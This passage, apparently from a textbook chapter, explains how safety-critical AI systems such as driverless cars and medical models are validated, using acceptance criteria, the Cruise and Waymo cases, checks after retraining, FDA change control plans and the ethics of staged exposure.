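ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the system, or restrict its use, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They expose the system to varied and realistic driving to discover some of the unknown hazardous scenarios and to estimate how much risk remains from the rest.

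A scenario of this kind occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer, and dragged her about 6 metres. Once engineers know of such a scenario, they can write a requirement and a test for it.

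The amount of driving follows from an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable. Suppose the town car may cause at most one serious injury in 100 million hours by braking without cause. A false stop injures someone only if another car is following too closely (10 percent of the time), its driver fails to stop (5 percent of those cases) and the crash is serious (2 percent of those). With these illustrative figures, the permitted rate of false stops is

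10⁻⁸ / (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

or one in 10,000 hours. By the no-failure formula, the validation target is about 30,000 hours without a false stop, instead of 300 million hours without a serious injury. The town car's 36 false alarms in 100,000 hours of shadow mode are well above the permitted rate, so the engineers have to improve the system and start the count again.

The driving must represent the operating domain as well as include enough clean hours, and the engineers must be able to defend the three percentages. If other cars follow too closely 30 percent of the time, for example, the target rises to 90,000 hours. In addition, no known scenario may leave a particular group of road users at unreasonable risk. A car that regularly fails to recognise wheelchair users would be unacceptable even if its average performance were excellent.

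### Evidence from cars on public roads

Some driverless cars have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. In a 2024 study, the insurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in four US cities with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury. At human drivers' claim rates, the same distance would have produced 78 and 26. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a true average of up to about 7 injury claims could plausibly produce only 2, and 7 is little more than a quarter of 26.

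The study is only partly independent, because employees of both companies wrote it. The insurer's data provide an outside benchmark, but private cars may make different journeys from taxis, and the injury claims were still open. The 25.3 million miles driven are also far too few to draw any conclusion about deaths, because human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths over that distance at the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

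University researchers with no stake in the cars have had less data to work with. In a 2024 study, Abdel-Aty and Ding compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driver-assistance or automated driving systems with about 35,000 crashes of conventional vehicles. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most matched situations, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and about twice the odds when turning. The researchers had no record of the miles driven in each condition, so these figures justify investigating low light but don't measure its risk.

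### Checks after retraining

Waymo's 25.3 million miles also cover several versions of its software, and a good average across them doesn't prove that the latest is as good. The problem is worse for a retrained component. Suppose the town car's new detector misses 174 of the 3,000 test pedestrians, compared with 186 for the old one. The old detector also missed 120 of those 174, but it found the other 54. The average has improved, but the car has become more dangerous for those 54 people, who may have something in common, such as using a wheelchair.

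After retraining, the engineers therefore have to repeat every check that depended on the old weights: the component test, the stress tests, any proofs, the comparison with the version on the car's processor, and the system tests in which the detector's behaviour matters. They can keep the hazard analysis and the tests that cover only the braking code, as long as the assumptions behind them still hold. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study had each adjusted the model to their own patients, so they were using four different models, and a fifth hospital would need its own check.

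In the United States, a company normally has to apply to the FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent retraining slow. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The company describes the planned changes in its original application, along with the methods for making and testing each one and an assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application.

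For an eye-screening model, the plan might permit retraining on images from a new camera. It would specify where the images come from, how the company keeps the test data separate from the training data, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. An update with lower sensitivity cannot be released under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a second disease, would need a new review. Setting the checks in advance speeds up approval, but the company still has to carry them out for every update.

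### Exposing people to an unproven system

Critics object that all validation in use exposes people to a system before anyone has shown that it is safe. The objection applies especially to pedestrians, who, unlike the patients in the Thai study, have not agreed to take part. Supporters of staged exposure reply that engineers can keep the risk small at each step and stop early. They add that waiting also harms people, such as patients whose eyesight deteriorates during a ten-week wait for a result.

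Whether the reply holds depends on which events the engineers count. By the no-failure formula, if none of these events occur in one stage, about 30 could still occur in a next stage that is ten times as long. Suppose the town car has completed 30,000 hours without a counted event and its makers plan another 300,000. If they counted only serious injuries, the next stage could still have about 30 of them. If they counted false stops, it could have about 30 false stops, which by the earlier percentages would cause 0.003 serious injuries on average. Staged exposure can therefore protect people well if each stage measures frequent, mild events that come before the serious ones, but it protects them poorly against a hazard with no such early events, like the one in San Francisco.

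The reply also depends on someone being able to step in when the system fails. In the Thai study, specialists read every image, so they could still catch disease that the model missed. In Tempe, the operator was supposed to provide the same protection but was watching her phone. A human fallback needs its own validation, such as measuring how quickly operators react after hours without an incident.

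Staged exposure is most justified when these conditions are in place before deployment expands. The first Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals before an outside team published the 2021 evaluation. A trial in a few hospitals could have revealed the problem by comparing the model's alerts, hidden from doctors, with the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.
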